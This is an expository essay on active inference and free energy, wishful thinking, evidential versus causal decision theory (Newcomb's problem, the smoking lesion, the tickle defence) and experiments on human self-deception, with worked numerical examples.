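### One quantity, two ways to lower it

*Predictive processing* is a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce *prediction error*, the gap between the predicted and actual input. Someone who expects a warm room and feels cold can reduce the error by concluding that the room is cold, or by turning on the heating. *Active inference*, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes both responses in one mathematical framework.

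Its measure of the gap is *variational free energy*. Suppose the agent senses *x*, and *z* is the state of the world behind it. The agent has a model *p* of how states and sensations go together, and a current belief *q* about *z*:

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big) - \log p(x)$$

The first term is the distance between the agent's belief and the belief that Bayes' rule would give. Perception changes *q* and can bring this term to zero. The second term, called *surprise*, is large when the model gives a low probability to what the agent senses. Action can lower surprise by changing *x*.

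In an example with invented numbers, an agent expects to have eaten 90% of the time. Its stomach feels full with probability 0.9 if it has eaten and 0.1 if it hasn't. Its stomach now feels empty.

| What the agent does | Free energy |
|---|---|
| Goes on assuming a 90% chance that it has eaten | 2.08 |
| Updates its belief about today by Bayes' rule | 1.71 |
| Updates, then eats until its stomach feels full | 0.20 |
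| Changes its model to expect a meal only 10% of the time, then updates | 0.20 |

The last two rows are equal, so an agent that gets used to starving lowers its free energy exactly as much as one that eats. Gottwald and Braun (2020) point out in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* that free energy is in itself only a measure of mismatch, so any biological content has to come from somewhere else. Something other than free energy must therefore determine which side of the mismatch stays fixed.

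### Stubborn predictions

Critics of predictive processing call this the *dark room problem*. If the brain only reduces prediction error, why don't people sit in a dark, silent room, where they can predict everything?

One answer is that organisms have fixed expectations of being fed, warm and safe. A hungry agent in a dark room keeps predicting a full stomach, and since the prediction won't change, the agent has to go and find food. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) calls this version of the theory *optimistic predictive processing*. In this version, a desire is just a prediction with high *precision*, meaning that the brain gives it so much weight that contrary evidence hardly changes it.

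This works well for simple movements. On this account, the brain raises an arm by predicting the sensations of an arm already raised. The prediction is briefly false, until reflexes move the arm and make it true.

When hunger lasts for hours, the false prediction does more damage. Suppose the agent in the example expects to have eaten 99% of the time instead of 90%. The higher expectation strengthens its motive to act, because eating then lowers its free energy by 2.11 instead of 1.52. But it also raises the agent's confidence that it has already eaten, despite its empty stomach, from 50% to 92%.

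Junker and colleagues borrow a further objection from the philosopher Colin Klein. A prediction that drives action must resist revision, or the agent would revise it instead of acting. But people also learn that things they used to pursue are no longer worth having. Someone who finds out that the water is contaminated should drop the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". If ordinary evidence can overturn this prediction, so can a long period of thirst without drinking, which is also evidence against it. The theorist could add an exception for contaminated water, but every other circumstance in which drinking is a mistake would need its own exception, and no creature could be born with all of them.

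Letting the agent adjust precision to the situation doesn't obviously help. If the agent raises the precision of whichever prediction it wants to come true, the theory reintroduces desire under another name.

### Keeping preferences apart

Newer versions of active inference store preferences separately from beliefs. The standard set-up has one table for the probability of each observation in each state, another for the dynamics, and a third for the outcomes the agent prefers. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but finds only blue wherever it goes. It updates its observation probabilities and comes to expect blue, but its stored preference for red stays the same. They conclude that such an agent has beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense, even though the literature often calls its preferences "prior beliefs".

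Storing preferences separately from beliefs isn't enough if the agent updates both in the same way. Junker and colleagues discuss 2021 simulations by Sajid and others, in which an agent learned its preferences by counting what it observed. When it met obstacles more often than the goal, it learned to prefer obstacles and seek them out. Because such an agent comes to prefer whatever it observes most often, it always succeeds by its own standard, even if it never reaches the original goal.

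Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, are less inclined to see a clean separation. They point out that control as inference adds the optimality variable to an otherwise unbiased model, while active inference builds the preferences into the model itself, which then predicts that the agent will get what it prefers. In their view, the model loses a degree of freedom this way, but the agent gains a reason to look for information, whereas an agent using control as inference explores at random.

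That reason comes from *expected free energy*, the score that the agent uses to compare plans. Nuijten and colleagues write it with three terms, which in simplified notation are

$$G(u)=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x\mid u)\,\|\,\hat p(x)\big)}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}-\underbrace{I(\theta;y\mid x)}_{\text{novelty}}$$

*u* is a plan, *x* is now the sequence of future states, *y* is the observations they produce, and θ is whatever the agent doesn't yet know about its environment. Lower scores are better. Risk is the distance between the states the agent predicts and its preferred states, which are written $\hat p$. Ambiguity is high when the states would produce unpredictable observations, and novelty is how much the agent would learn about θ by following the plan.

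Expected free energy ($G$) sensibly favors the safe act (−3) over the gamble (0 with probability 0.1, otherwise −10), because the agent predicts the spin using the true odds and only then compares the prediction with its preferences. If its preference for each result is proportional to the exponential of the reward, and nothing is hidden, the safe act has a risk of 3.05 and the gamble 8.72. An agent that picks each act with probability proportional to $e^{-G}$ then gambles about 0.34% of the time.

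The risk term rewards an agent for matching its preferred distribution, not for getting what it likes best. Suppose an agent's preferences put 0.7 on coffee and 0.3 on tea. One machine always serves coffee, and another serves coffee 70% of the time and tea 30%. The first has a risk of 0.36 and the second has none, so the agent picks the unreliable machine.

Gottwald and Braun show that the ambiguity term can reverse such a choice even when the odds of each drink stay the same. In the version they examine, risk compares predicted and preferred observations. If the modeler says that the second machine is randomly in a "coffee state" or a "tea state", each of which always produces its own drink, ambiguity is zero and the agent still prefers that machine. If the modeler instead gives the machine a single state that produces either drink at random, ambiguity adds 0.61 and the agent prefers the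 machine that always serves coffee.

Gottwald and Braun also doubt that a single quantity governs both perception and action. In ordinary variational inference, the agent fits its beliefs to a fixed target. In the most popular form of active inference, the target contains the expected free energy, which depends on the beliefs being fitted. Practitioners mostly ignore this and alternate between two minimisations, so perception and action lower different free energies. Another form has a fixed target, but Gottwald and Braun show that it is just control as inference, which overrates the gamble.

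*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) proves that the standard active inference scheme can guarantee reward-maximising actions only when it plans one step ahead. A recursive version, called *sophisticated inference*, can do so over any finite number of steps.

Nuijten and colleagues (2026) try to answer the complaint about two free energies. They add priors to the model, chosen so that minimising one ordinary free energy also minimises the expected free energy of plans. They tested this in a maze with a reward in one of two arms and a cue that shows which arm. In all 200 runs, their agent visited the cue and found the reward. The same planner without the information-seeking priors never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time. In a maze where chance also affected movement, the new method succeeded every time, compared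 with 94% for sophisticated inference and 61% for the standard scheme. On a larger task, finding a key and unlocking a door, it succeeded 89% of the time, as did planning inference, which has no such priors.

The extra priors still depend on the beliefs the agent is computing, so the target changes during the calculation. Nuijten and colleagues found that their calculations converged reliably in every environment they tried, which is encouraging but doesn't prove they always will.

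### Beliefs as steps in a plan

The essay *Backchaining causes wishful thinking* gives a different explanation, which doesn't involve free energy. Backchaining means planning backward from a goal. The planner finds something that would achieve the goal, then something that would make that possible, and so on until it reaches a step it can take now.

According to the essay, minds treat believing as one more action of this kind. Suppose someone wants to buy a house next year. They could buy it if they got a raise, and they would get a raise if their boss were pleased. The boss smiled on Tuesday, so they conclude that the boss is pleased. The planner only needed a way to satisfy the last condition, so once it found one, it had no reason to check whether the boss smiles at everyone.

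The same shortcut is harmless for physical actions, because they mostly work and it's obvious when they don't. Someone who puts a rock in a fire doesn't have to weigh the evidence that the rock is in the fire. But adopting a belief doesn't make it true, and it may be a long time before anything shows that it's false.

The feedback matters a lot when steps are unreliable. Suppose a plan has ten steps and each works 60% of the time. If the planner sees every failure and can retry the failed step, it will finish after about 17 attempts on average. Suppose instead that the ten steps are independent beliefs, each 60% likely to be true, and the planner checks none of them. The plan looks just as complete as the first one, but the chance that all ten beliefs are true is only 0.6%.

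The essay guesses that evolution extended an old mechanism for planning actions to beliefs, but it offers no experiments. It also overstates the role of the search's direction. Da Costa and colleagues describe *backward induction*, which starts from the last decision and works back to the first, and which provably finds the best policy. It avoids wishful thinking because it weighs every outcome of each step by its probability, including the bad ones. A planner that worked forward could be just as wishful if it accepted each step on the strength of one favourable sign. The problem lies in the test for accepting a belief. A planner would be safer if "believe that the boss is pleased" were not an available step and it could only plan to find out whether the boss is pleased, because it would then control whether it checks but not the result.

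### Separate training for beliefs and plans

Many AI systems guard against planning that changes beliefs instead of the world by training three components on different objectives. The world model learns only from its prediction errors. A second component learns to estimate future reward, and only the third, which chooses actions, learns to obtain more of it. If the world model makes a false but favorable prediction, training does not reinforce it for being favorable, and the next observation pushes the model to correct it.

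Some accounts of the brain propose a similar division, in which reward trains the frontal regions that control planning and movement, while sensory regions learn mainly from prediction errors. The brain can then use accurate predictions to reject plans that depend on something absurd. This would explain why people think wishfully about their prospects but rarely about whether there is a chair in front of them.

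Reward can bias an agent's beliefs through attention, even if it never trains the world model directly, because choosing what to think about is also an action that reward can train. *Valence & Beliefs* (2023) explains motivated reasoning in this way. *Valence* here is a brain signal that marks a thought as worth pursuing or dropping, which steers people toward some considerations and away from others. Someone who checks their bank balance only after payday will update correctly on each figure but still overestimate their usual balance, unless they allow for when they looked. The essay treats anxious rumination as an exception, in which involuntary attention keeps a person on a thought they strongly want to avoid.

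### Choosing a belief at a price

Economists have asked whether a person might be better off with false beliefs. In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker assume that people enjoy looking forward to good things, so optimism is pleasant in itself. Its cost is that people act on what they believe and so make worse decisions. In a simplified version, a person holds the belief $\hat p$ that maximises

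$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[u(a)]+\mathbb{E}_{p}[u(a)]$$

where *p* is the true probability, *u* is the utility of the result, *w* is the weight on anticipation, and *a* is the act that looks best under $\hat p$. The first term is what the person expects and the second is what they get on average.

With *w* = 1, an agent choosing between the safe act and the gamble should stay realistic. If it plays safe, it expects −3 and gets −3, for a total of −6. If it convinces itself that the wheel will win, it expects 0 but gets −9, for a total of −9. Self-deception gives a better total only if *w* is above 2. If the agent has no choice and must spin the wheel, false confidence improves the total from −18 to −9. So the model predicts the most optimism where no choice depends on the belief. It also predicts some optimism in many ordinary decisions, because a slightly wrong belief usually leads to a slightly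 wrong choice, which does very little harm.

Andrew Caplin and John Leahy's *Wishful Thinking* (2019) instead penalizes departures from the evidence directly, using a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The resulting beliefs have the same form as optimistic dynamics, so a huge possible loss does little to discourage them. Brunnermeier and Parker's agent is more cautious and would need a *w* of about 300 before it fooled itself if losing the gamble gave −1,000.

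*Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) proposes a psychological model in which the mind unconsciously makes an accurate estimate of each hypothesis's probability, using Bayes' rule, and then consciously believes whichever hypothesis has the highest expected value. In one example, a hypothesis has a probability of only 0.2. Accepting it is worth 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false, so its expected value is 3.6. Accepting the alternative is worth 2, so the person believes the less likely hypothesis. Rigoli compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet even if God's existence is improbable. He intends the model to clarify what motivated reasoning would involve, and leaves open how much of it people actually do.

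Jan Engelmann, Maël Lebreton and colleagues tested for wishful thinking in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024). Participants had to identify visual patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. They were worse at recognising the threatening patterns, especially when the images were ambiguous. Paying participants more for accuracy helped only when extra effort could make the image clearer. The bias disappeared when the patterns signalled monetary gains. This doesn't fit easily with a theory based on the pleasure of anticipation, and suggests that people distort their beliefs more to reduce dread than to feel hopeful.

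## Evidential and causal decision theory on what an act can change

People who have just visited a doctor are ill more often than people who haven't, so staying at home is evidence of good health, although it makes nobody healthier. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, use this example to distinguish correlation from the effect of an act. Someone who stays at home for this reason may have no false beliefs, unlike the wishful thinker. The mistake, if it is one, is treating the evidence as a reason to act. Philosophers disagree about when such evidence should count as a reason, and the two main positions are evidential and causal decision theory.

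### Two ways to average

In both theories, the agent picks the act with the highest expected *utility*, a number for how much it wants a result. The theories differ in the probabilities they use as weights. In *evidential decision theory*, the weights are the probabilities of each state of the world, *s*, given the act:

$$V(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,u(s,a)$$

The act with the highest *V* is the one the agent would be happiest to learn that it had chosen. *Causal decision theory* first separates the facts that the agent can't influence, *K*, from those that it can, *C*:

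$$U(a)=\sum_K P(K)\sum_C P(C\mid K,a)\,u(C,K,a)$$

This is Brian Skyrms's 1980 formula. In David Lewis's 1981 version, each *K* is a *dependency hypothesis*, a full statement of how the things the agent cares about depend on its acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows that the two versions agree once the inner sum is written out. *P(K)* is not conditional on the act, so when choosing, the agent ignores anything it might learn about *K* from its own choice.

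Evidential and causal decision theory both value the gamble at −9 when the player chooses between it and the safe act. The gamble's result belongs in *C* if someone spins the wheel after the player chooses, and in *K* if a dealer sealed the result beforehand, but the theories would disagree only if the dealer knew something about the player.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the following problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the player chooses, a reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicts that the player will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

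Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works the case with a 90% chance that the million is there if the player takes one box, and a 10% chance if the player takes both. The evidential values are

$$V(\text{one})=0.9\times 1{,}000{,}000=900{,}000$$
$$V(\text{both})=0.9\times 1{,}000+0.1\times 1{,}001{,}000=101{,}000$$

so an evidential reasoner takes one box. A causal reasoner puts the contents of the box in *K*, with some probability *p* that the million is there. One box is then worth 1,000,000*p* and both are worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is.

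With these prizes, the theories disagree whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, argue that weak versions of the problem are therefore common, such as when employers try to predict whether an employee will be trustworthy. They also cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% taking one.

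### What belongs on the list

The causal formula doesn't sort facts into *K* and *C*, and it works only if the agent has sorted them correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who reasons that he shouldn't study because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. Suppose passing is worth 10, the effort of studying is worth -1, and studying raises his chance of passing from 0.4 to 0.8. He thinks he is equally likely to study or not, so his overall chance of passing is 0.6. If he puts "I will pass" in *K*, he treats something he can influence as already settled, so studying comes out at 5 and not studying at 6. If he correctly puts it in *C*, studying comes out at 7 and not studying at 4.

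A more tempting mistake in Newcomb's problem is to use "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" as the states in *K*. The player can influence which one holds, because once the money is in place, the player's choice settles whether the prediction was right. If these states are given probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the causal formula gives 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both, which are exactly the evidential values.

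Everitt and colleagues show that a modeler can reverse causal decision theory's answer without changing any probability that the agent could check. In the usual model, a hidden state records whether the opaque box is full. The modeler can instead remove the hidden state and have the million appear by chance when the agent opens the box, with probability 0.9 if the agent takes one box and 0.1 if it takes both. The evidential values stay the same, but a causal agent now takes one box. They call it an open question how to decide, in general, which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

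An evidential reasoner does not need a list of the variables its act can influence, which is an advantage for anyone who finds causation obscure. The drawback is that the reasoner has no way to record that an act is correlated with an outcome but does not cause it.

### The smoking lesion

That drawback is clearest in a case usually called the *smoking lesion*. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion or gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Smokers then get cancer more often, and someone who enjoys smoking must decide whether to give it up.

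Since smoking does cause cancer, Everitt and colleagues prefer a version with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Half of all people have the parasite. When they see a kitten, 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people stroke it. Stroking the kitten has a utility of 1, and having the parasite has a utility of −10. By Bayes' rule, the probability of infection is 0.8 for someone who strokes the kitten and 0.2 for someone who doesn't.

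| Act | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke the kitten | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 |
| Leave it alone | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5 |

The evidential reasoner leaves the kitten alone, gives up a small pleasure, and is exactly as likely to be infected as before. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a reprint of the 1981 paper, calls this "an irrational policy of managing the news". Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, puts the complaint as a contrast between improving the world one is in and giving oneself good news about it. (Experiments on self-control have looked for the same habit in people.)

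I find the charge convincing for the kitten but harder to accept for Newcomb's problem, where the people who manage the news get the million. Yet the two problems have the same structure, because in each the act is correlated with a hidden fact that it doesn't affect. Anyone who wants to stroke the kitten and also take one box has to explain why the two cases should be treated differently.

### The tickle defence

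Some evidentialists reply that a sensible evidential reasoner would stroke the kitten. The parasite presumably works by producing an urge, and people can notice their urges. Suppose that 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people feel the urge, and that the parasite influences behaviour in no other way. Someone who feels the urge has an 80% chance of being infected, and acting on it is no further evidence of infection. Stroking the kitten is then worth −7 and leaving it alone −8. For someone without the urge, the values are −1 and −2. Stroking is better by 1 in both cases, as in the causal calculation.

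This is the *tickle defence*, named after the imagined sensation that reveals the hidden cause. Ellery Eells extended it in the early 1980s to cases without any sensation. He argued that a common cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires therefore learns nothing more about the cause from its act. The same argument applies to Newcomb's problem, so Eells's evidential reasoner takes both boxes.

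Lewis agreed that a fully rational agent with perfect self-knowledge would never face a Newcomb problem, but he thought a decision theory should also guide people who don't know their own minds so well. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, adds that the tickle defence of evidential decision theory borrows from causal decision theory. An agent who notices their urge to act is in effect conditioning on a confounder, and an evidential reasoner needs some way of telling which variables to condition on.

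Vassend also offers a case with no predictor and no lesion. Your computer mostly works but sometimes freezes, you know nothing about repairs, and there is no repair shop nearby. You should leave it alone, because leaving it alone won't change how it works and tinkering will probably make it worse. Vassend argues that an evidential reasoner can't hold both of those beliefs. Suppose the computer will work with probability 0.95 if you leave it alone and 0.5 if you tinker, and you think there is an 80% chance that you'll leave it alone. The overall probability that it will work is then 0.86. Learning that you left it alone raises that to 0.95, so in evidential terms doing nothing counts as an improvement. An evidential reasoner with these numbers would still leave the computer alone, so the example is an objection to the theory's explanation of why that is best more than to its advice.

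### Thinking until the correlation fades

Eells assumed that deliberation would uncover everything the act could reveal. Skyrms tested this assumption with a model of an agent facing Newcomb's problem that repeatedly revises the probability that it will take both boxes. The agent raises this probability when taking both boxes has the higher evidential value and lowers it otherwise. As the agent becomes surer of its choice, the link between its act and the million weakens.

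An undecided agent starts with a strong link between its choice and the million, so it moves toward taking one box. The link weakens as the agent becomes surer of its choice. With the usual prizes, taking both boxes becomes better once the probability of the million differs by less than 0.001 between the two acts. The agent therefore stops where the difference is exactly 0.001, almost but never fully certain of taking one box. Only an agent that starts out nearly certain of taking both boxes ends up taking them.

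Huttegger objects that this agent stops deliberating too early. Its two options have equal values, but it still has more to learn, because its choice would tell it something about the box. In his model, the link between the choice and the box keeps weakening for as long as the agent deliberates, whichever option it is leaning toward. The agent may lean toward taking one box for a while, but it starts to favor taking both when the difference falls below the threshold, and it ends up certain that it will take both. Huttegger shows that this result, and therefore the agreement, holds across a wide class of models.

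It depends on the agent being able to discover whatever the predictor knows. If the predictor understands the agent better than the agent ever could, some of the link remains however much the agent reflects, and the two theories may still disagree. Huttegger says that such an agent doesn't act with *integrity*, meaning that it thinks something other than its beliefs, desires and decision rule influences its choice. He regards this as a defect in the agent's situation more than in evidential decision theory, and notes that a causal reasoner can be in the same position.

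How much self-knowledge the agent needs depends on the stakes. For the kitten, stroking becomes the better evidential choice once the chance of infection differs by less than 0.1 between the acts, a threshold a hundred times that for Newcomb's problem. An evidential reasoner who still found a difference of 0.05 in each case after reflection would stroke the kitten and take one box. This is one way to explain the difference between the two problems, but it makes the answer depend on the size of the prizes, and few people on either side would defend it on those grounds.

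### When evidential reasoners do better

The usual argument for taking one box is that people who do so get richer. Causal theorists answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the problem rewards irrationality, because those who took one box would have had another $1,000 if they had taken both. A causal theorist can also recommend becoming the kind of person who takes one box, if there is still time to affect the prediction.

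A *prisoner's dilemma* between twins is a harder case for this answer. The twins choose separately whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that twin gets 0 and the other gets 4. Suppose they think so alike that they make the same choice 90% of the time. Cooperating then has an evidential value of 2.7, and refusing has 1.3. A causal reasoner refuses, because refusing is better by 1 whatever the other twin does, so two causal reasoners usually end up with 1 each.

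*Can you control the past?* considers an extreme case, deterministic twins who are exact copies in identical rooms. Whatever one writes on a whiteboard, the other writes too, even light-years away. No signal passes between the rooms, so a causal reasoner counts the other whiteboard as outside its influence. The essay concludes that causal decision theory is wrong, but its view of what should replace it is more tentative. If we think of the agent as choosing what its kind of mind does in that kind of room, the other whiteboard does vary with the choice. The disagreement is then about what an agent is, and more facts about the rooms wouldn't settle it.

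Evidential reasoners will also pay to avoid information. In a variant of Newcomb's problem from Everitt and colleagues, the player may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. A player who has seen the contents takes both boxes under either theory, because the choice no longer gives evidence about what is inside. An evidential reasoner therefore expects $501,000 from looking and $990,000 from not looking and taking one box, and would pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking, even though looking is free.

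In another variant, the player can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines them $2,000 if they take both boxes. A causal reasoner signs because the contract leads the predictor to put the million in the box, which makes signing worth $700,000, compared with $501,000 for not signing. An evidential reasoner would take one box anyway, so they don't sign and keep the $300,000.

### One decision after another

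Evidential decision theory has two versions when an agent makes several choices in a row. Everitt and colleagues distinguish an agent that treats only its next action as evidence from one that treats its whole policy as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. Causal decision theory has only one version, because intervening to set future actions gives the agent no evidence about the present.

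Their example adds a doctor to the parasite story. A visit lowers the agent's utility by 4 and removes any infection. An agent that skips the doctor always meets a kitten if it is healthy, and meets one 20% of the time if it is infected. Both evidential agents would leave a kitten alone. The one that considers only its next action values skipping the doctor at −4.3, so it goes. The one that considers its whole policy treats the fact that it wouldn't stroke a kitten as evidence that it is healthy. It values skipping the doctor at −3.5, so it doesn't go. A causal agent goes because it values skipping the doctor at −4.4, even if it strokes any kitten it meets.

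Skipping the doctor because of how one would treat a kitten one hasn't met is a very clear case of managing the news. Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers end up with. They conclude that neither theory is the final answer, because causal reasoners do worse in the Newcomb cases and evidential reasoners do worse in the parasite cases.

### Is control as inference evidential decision theory?

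Like evidential decision theory, control as inference treats the agent's action as another random variable, and its planner also becomes unjustifiably optimistic. People therefore often describe it as evidential decision theory in different notation. If that were right, replacing conditioning with intervening would remove the optimism. Fyksen (2024) takes roughly this view in *Mitigating Overestimation in Stochastic Environments*, attributing overestimation to conditional probabilities and using the *do*-operator to correct it.

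The gamble shows why the diagnosis fails for the basic planner. An evidential reasoner calculates the probability of winning given that it gambles, gets 10%, and plays safe. A planner that conditions on success calculates the probability of winning given that it both gambles and succeeds. That extra condition raises the figure to 99.96% and is the sole source of the planner's error.

Intervening on the act changes neither number. Schulte and Poupart prove that if *x* includes all the direct causes of an act, then for any outcome *y*

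$$P(y\mid x,\,do(a))=P(y\mid x,\,a)$$

In the standard planning model, the policy depends only on the observed state. Anything else that affects the choice, such as a coin toss, has no connection to what happens next. So $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is already the probability under intervention, and evidential and causal reasoners agree. If someone forces the agent to gamble and we then condition on success, the probability of a win is still 99.96%.

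For a single choice, an act's chance of success is its evidential value when the utility of a result is the exponential of its reward. If the action prior is uniform, the planner therefore prefers the same act as an evidential reasoner with this utility. But a causal reasoner with this utility would choose that act too, so the preference for gambling comes from the exponential utility.

Levine's correction is neutral between causal and evidential decision theory. It can look like a switch to the causal theory because it stops the planner from revising the dynamics, but the dynamics it fixes are the same $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that an evidential reasoner uses.

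### Hidden common causes

Conditioning and intervening stop agreeing when something the reasoner can't see influences both the act and the outcome. In an example from Schulte and Poupart, a footballer shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A shot scores if the shooter is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is unhealthy. The shooter and goalkeeper are each healthy half of the time, independently of each other. A coach who can't see the shooter's health finds that half of the shots from close range go in. If the coach orders a player close to the goal to shoot regardless of health, the chance of scoring is only a quarter, because the player will be unhealthy half of the time. The player knows their own health, so they get the same answer from conditioning and intervening.

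Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning from its own experience is in the player's position because it knows what causes its actions. Eells also assumed that agents know this, but the assumption fails in the cases of the parasite and the predictor. It can also fail for a program trained on records of other agents. Like the coach, the program observes their choices but not what caused them, and it can then treat its own actions as evidence about facts it has never observed.

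A change to the gamble lets us compare all three ways of reasoning. Suppose the dealer is now a good judge of character and likes to reward bold players. Half of all envelopes contain a win, but the share is 90% among players who gamble and 10% among players who don't. As before, a win is worth 0, a loss −10 and the safe act −3.

| Probability of a win | Wheel | Dealer's envelope |
|---|---|---|
| If someone makes the agent gamble | 10% | 50% |
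| Given that the agent gambles | 10% | 90% |
| Given that the agent gambles and succeeds | 99.96% | 99.9995% |
| If someone makes the agent gamble, given success | 99.96% | 99.995% |

Causal and evidential reasoners both play safe with the wheel. With the envelope, a causal reasoner values the gamble at −5 and still plays safe, while an evidential reasoner values it at −1 and takes it. Intervening removes the dealer's influence from the estimate, which falls from 90% to 50%. But if a planner also conditions on success, the same change lowers its estimate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

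## Evidence from human self-control

The evidential reasoner who leaves the kitten alone gives up a pleasure for evidence of not having a parasite. Experiments suggest that people sometimes make similar choices, mostly without noticing. Such reasoning may help people resist temptation, because giving in today is evidence that they will give in tomorrow. This reasoning is not always a mistake, since what people expect of themselves can change what they later do. A simpler error is to plan on having more willpower than one will have.

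### The cold-water experiment

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 students to hold a forearm in cold water for as long as they could. The researchers then told them, falsely, that people have one of two types of heart, and that one type means more illness and an earlier death. Half the students heard that people with healthy hearts tolerate cold water better after exercise, and the other half heard that they tolerate it worse. Everyone then exercised and repeated the test.

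Leaving an arm in water can't change the type of heart a person was born with. Yet most students kept their arm in longer the second time if they had been told that endurance was a good sign, and took it out sooner if they had been told it was a bad sign. Exercise alone can't explain this, because the two groups shifted in opposite directions.

Most students also denied having tried to change their result, according to the Stanford University News Service. The few who admitted it were less confident in the diagnosis, reasonably, since a result that someone produces on purpose is weak evidence about their heart. The result can therefore reassure a student only if they don't notice that they produced it.

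Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the students who denied trying also believed, unconsciously, that they had tried. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, accepts that they tried but argues that their behavior can be explained without the unconscious belief, because they wanted healthy hearts and believed that a certain result would indicate one. Similarly, someone might go to law school to win their parents' love while sincerely thinking that they just want to be a lawyer. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, reply that something in the student's mind must have registered both the natural endurance and the altered one to produce the difference.

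Later experiments showed the same pattern with other tasks. In *Effort denial in self-deception* (Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman, 2014), women changed their tolerance of pain to get good news about the future quality of their skin, but their reports of how hard they had tried shifted in the opposite direction. The researchers found a similar mismatch when they told participants that success at finding hidden pictures was linked to self-control. They suggest that people divide their belief between two explanations of an act, that they chose it and that it was beyond their control, and shift the balance to suit themselves.

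Self-deception should be easier when the facts are vague. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) told participants that their speed at tracking dots indicated above-average or below-average intelligence. Across four experiments, self-deception appeared only when the feedback described their performance in vague terms instead of exact numbers.

Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment, with 315 students, was about voting. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, participants imagined supporting one of two parties in an election. Each party had 4 million supporters, and there were also 4 million independents. Some participants read that the independents would decide the election. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more of its supporters to vote would win.

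One vote has the same effect under both theories, but under the second, a supporter who votes also gets the good news that like-minded people are probably voting too. Students who read the second theory were more likely to say they would vote. As in the prisoner's dilemma between twins, each person's choice is evidence about what similar people will do. This experiment is weaker than the first because the students only said how they would act in an imaginary country.

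### Diagnostic utility

Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, turn this motive into a model of choice. They add *diagnostic utility*, the pleasure or pain of what an act reveals about oneself, to the ordinary utility of its results:

$$U(x)=u(x,\theta_0)+\lambda\sum_\theta v(\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the act, θ is the level of a trait such as generosity or appetite, and $\theta_0$ is the person's actual level. The function *v* measures how much they would like to learn that their level is θ, $p(\theta\mid x)$ is what they conclude about θ after choosing *x*, and λ is the weight they give to such news. The model assumes that people can't discover $\theta_0$ by introspection, even though it influences what they choose.

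Dieting shows why this might matter. One dessert hardly affects anyone's weight, so refusing it has little physical benefit. But the refusal may still be good news to the dieter. Prelec and Bodner work through a similar temptation, which we can adapt to a dessert using invented numbers.

Suppose the pull of a dessert is the sum of the dieter's general appetite for sweets and the appeal of this dessert. Each of the two is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Eating gives a pleasure equal to the pull and has a drawback of 2/3. A dieter who cared only about the difference would eat whenever the pull was above 2/3, which happens 78% of the time.

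Suppose the dieter also wants to have a small appetite, so that lowering their estimate of it by 0.1 is worth 0.1. They will then eat only if the pull is above 1, so they now eat only 50% of the time. Under that rule, eating raises the estimate of their appetite from 1/2 to 2/3, and refusing lowers it to 1/3. Refusing is therefore worth 1/3 more as news, which equals the net pleasure of a dessert with a pull of 1.

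This dieter knows that the wish for good news influences the choice and allows for it, so the good and bad news balance out and the average estimate of their appetite stays at the true average, 0.5. A less self-aware dieter would take each refusal at face value, as proof that the pull was below 2/3. They would refuse slightly more often, 52% of the time, but would estimate their appetite at only 0.39 on average. Prelec and Bodner suspect that most people are closer to the second dieter.

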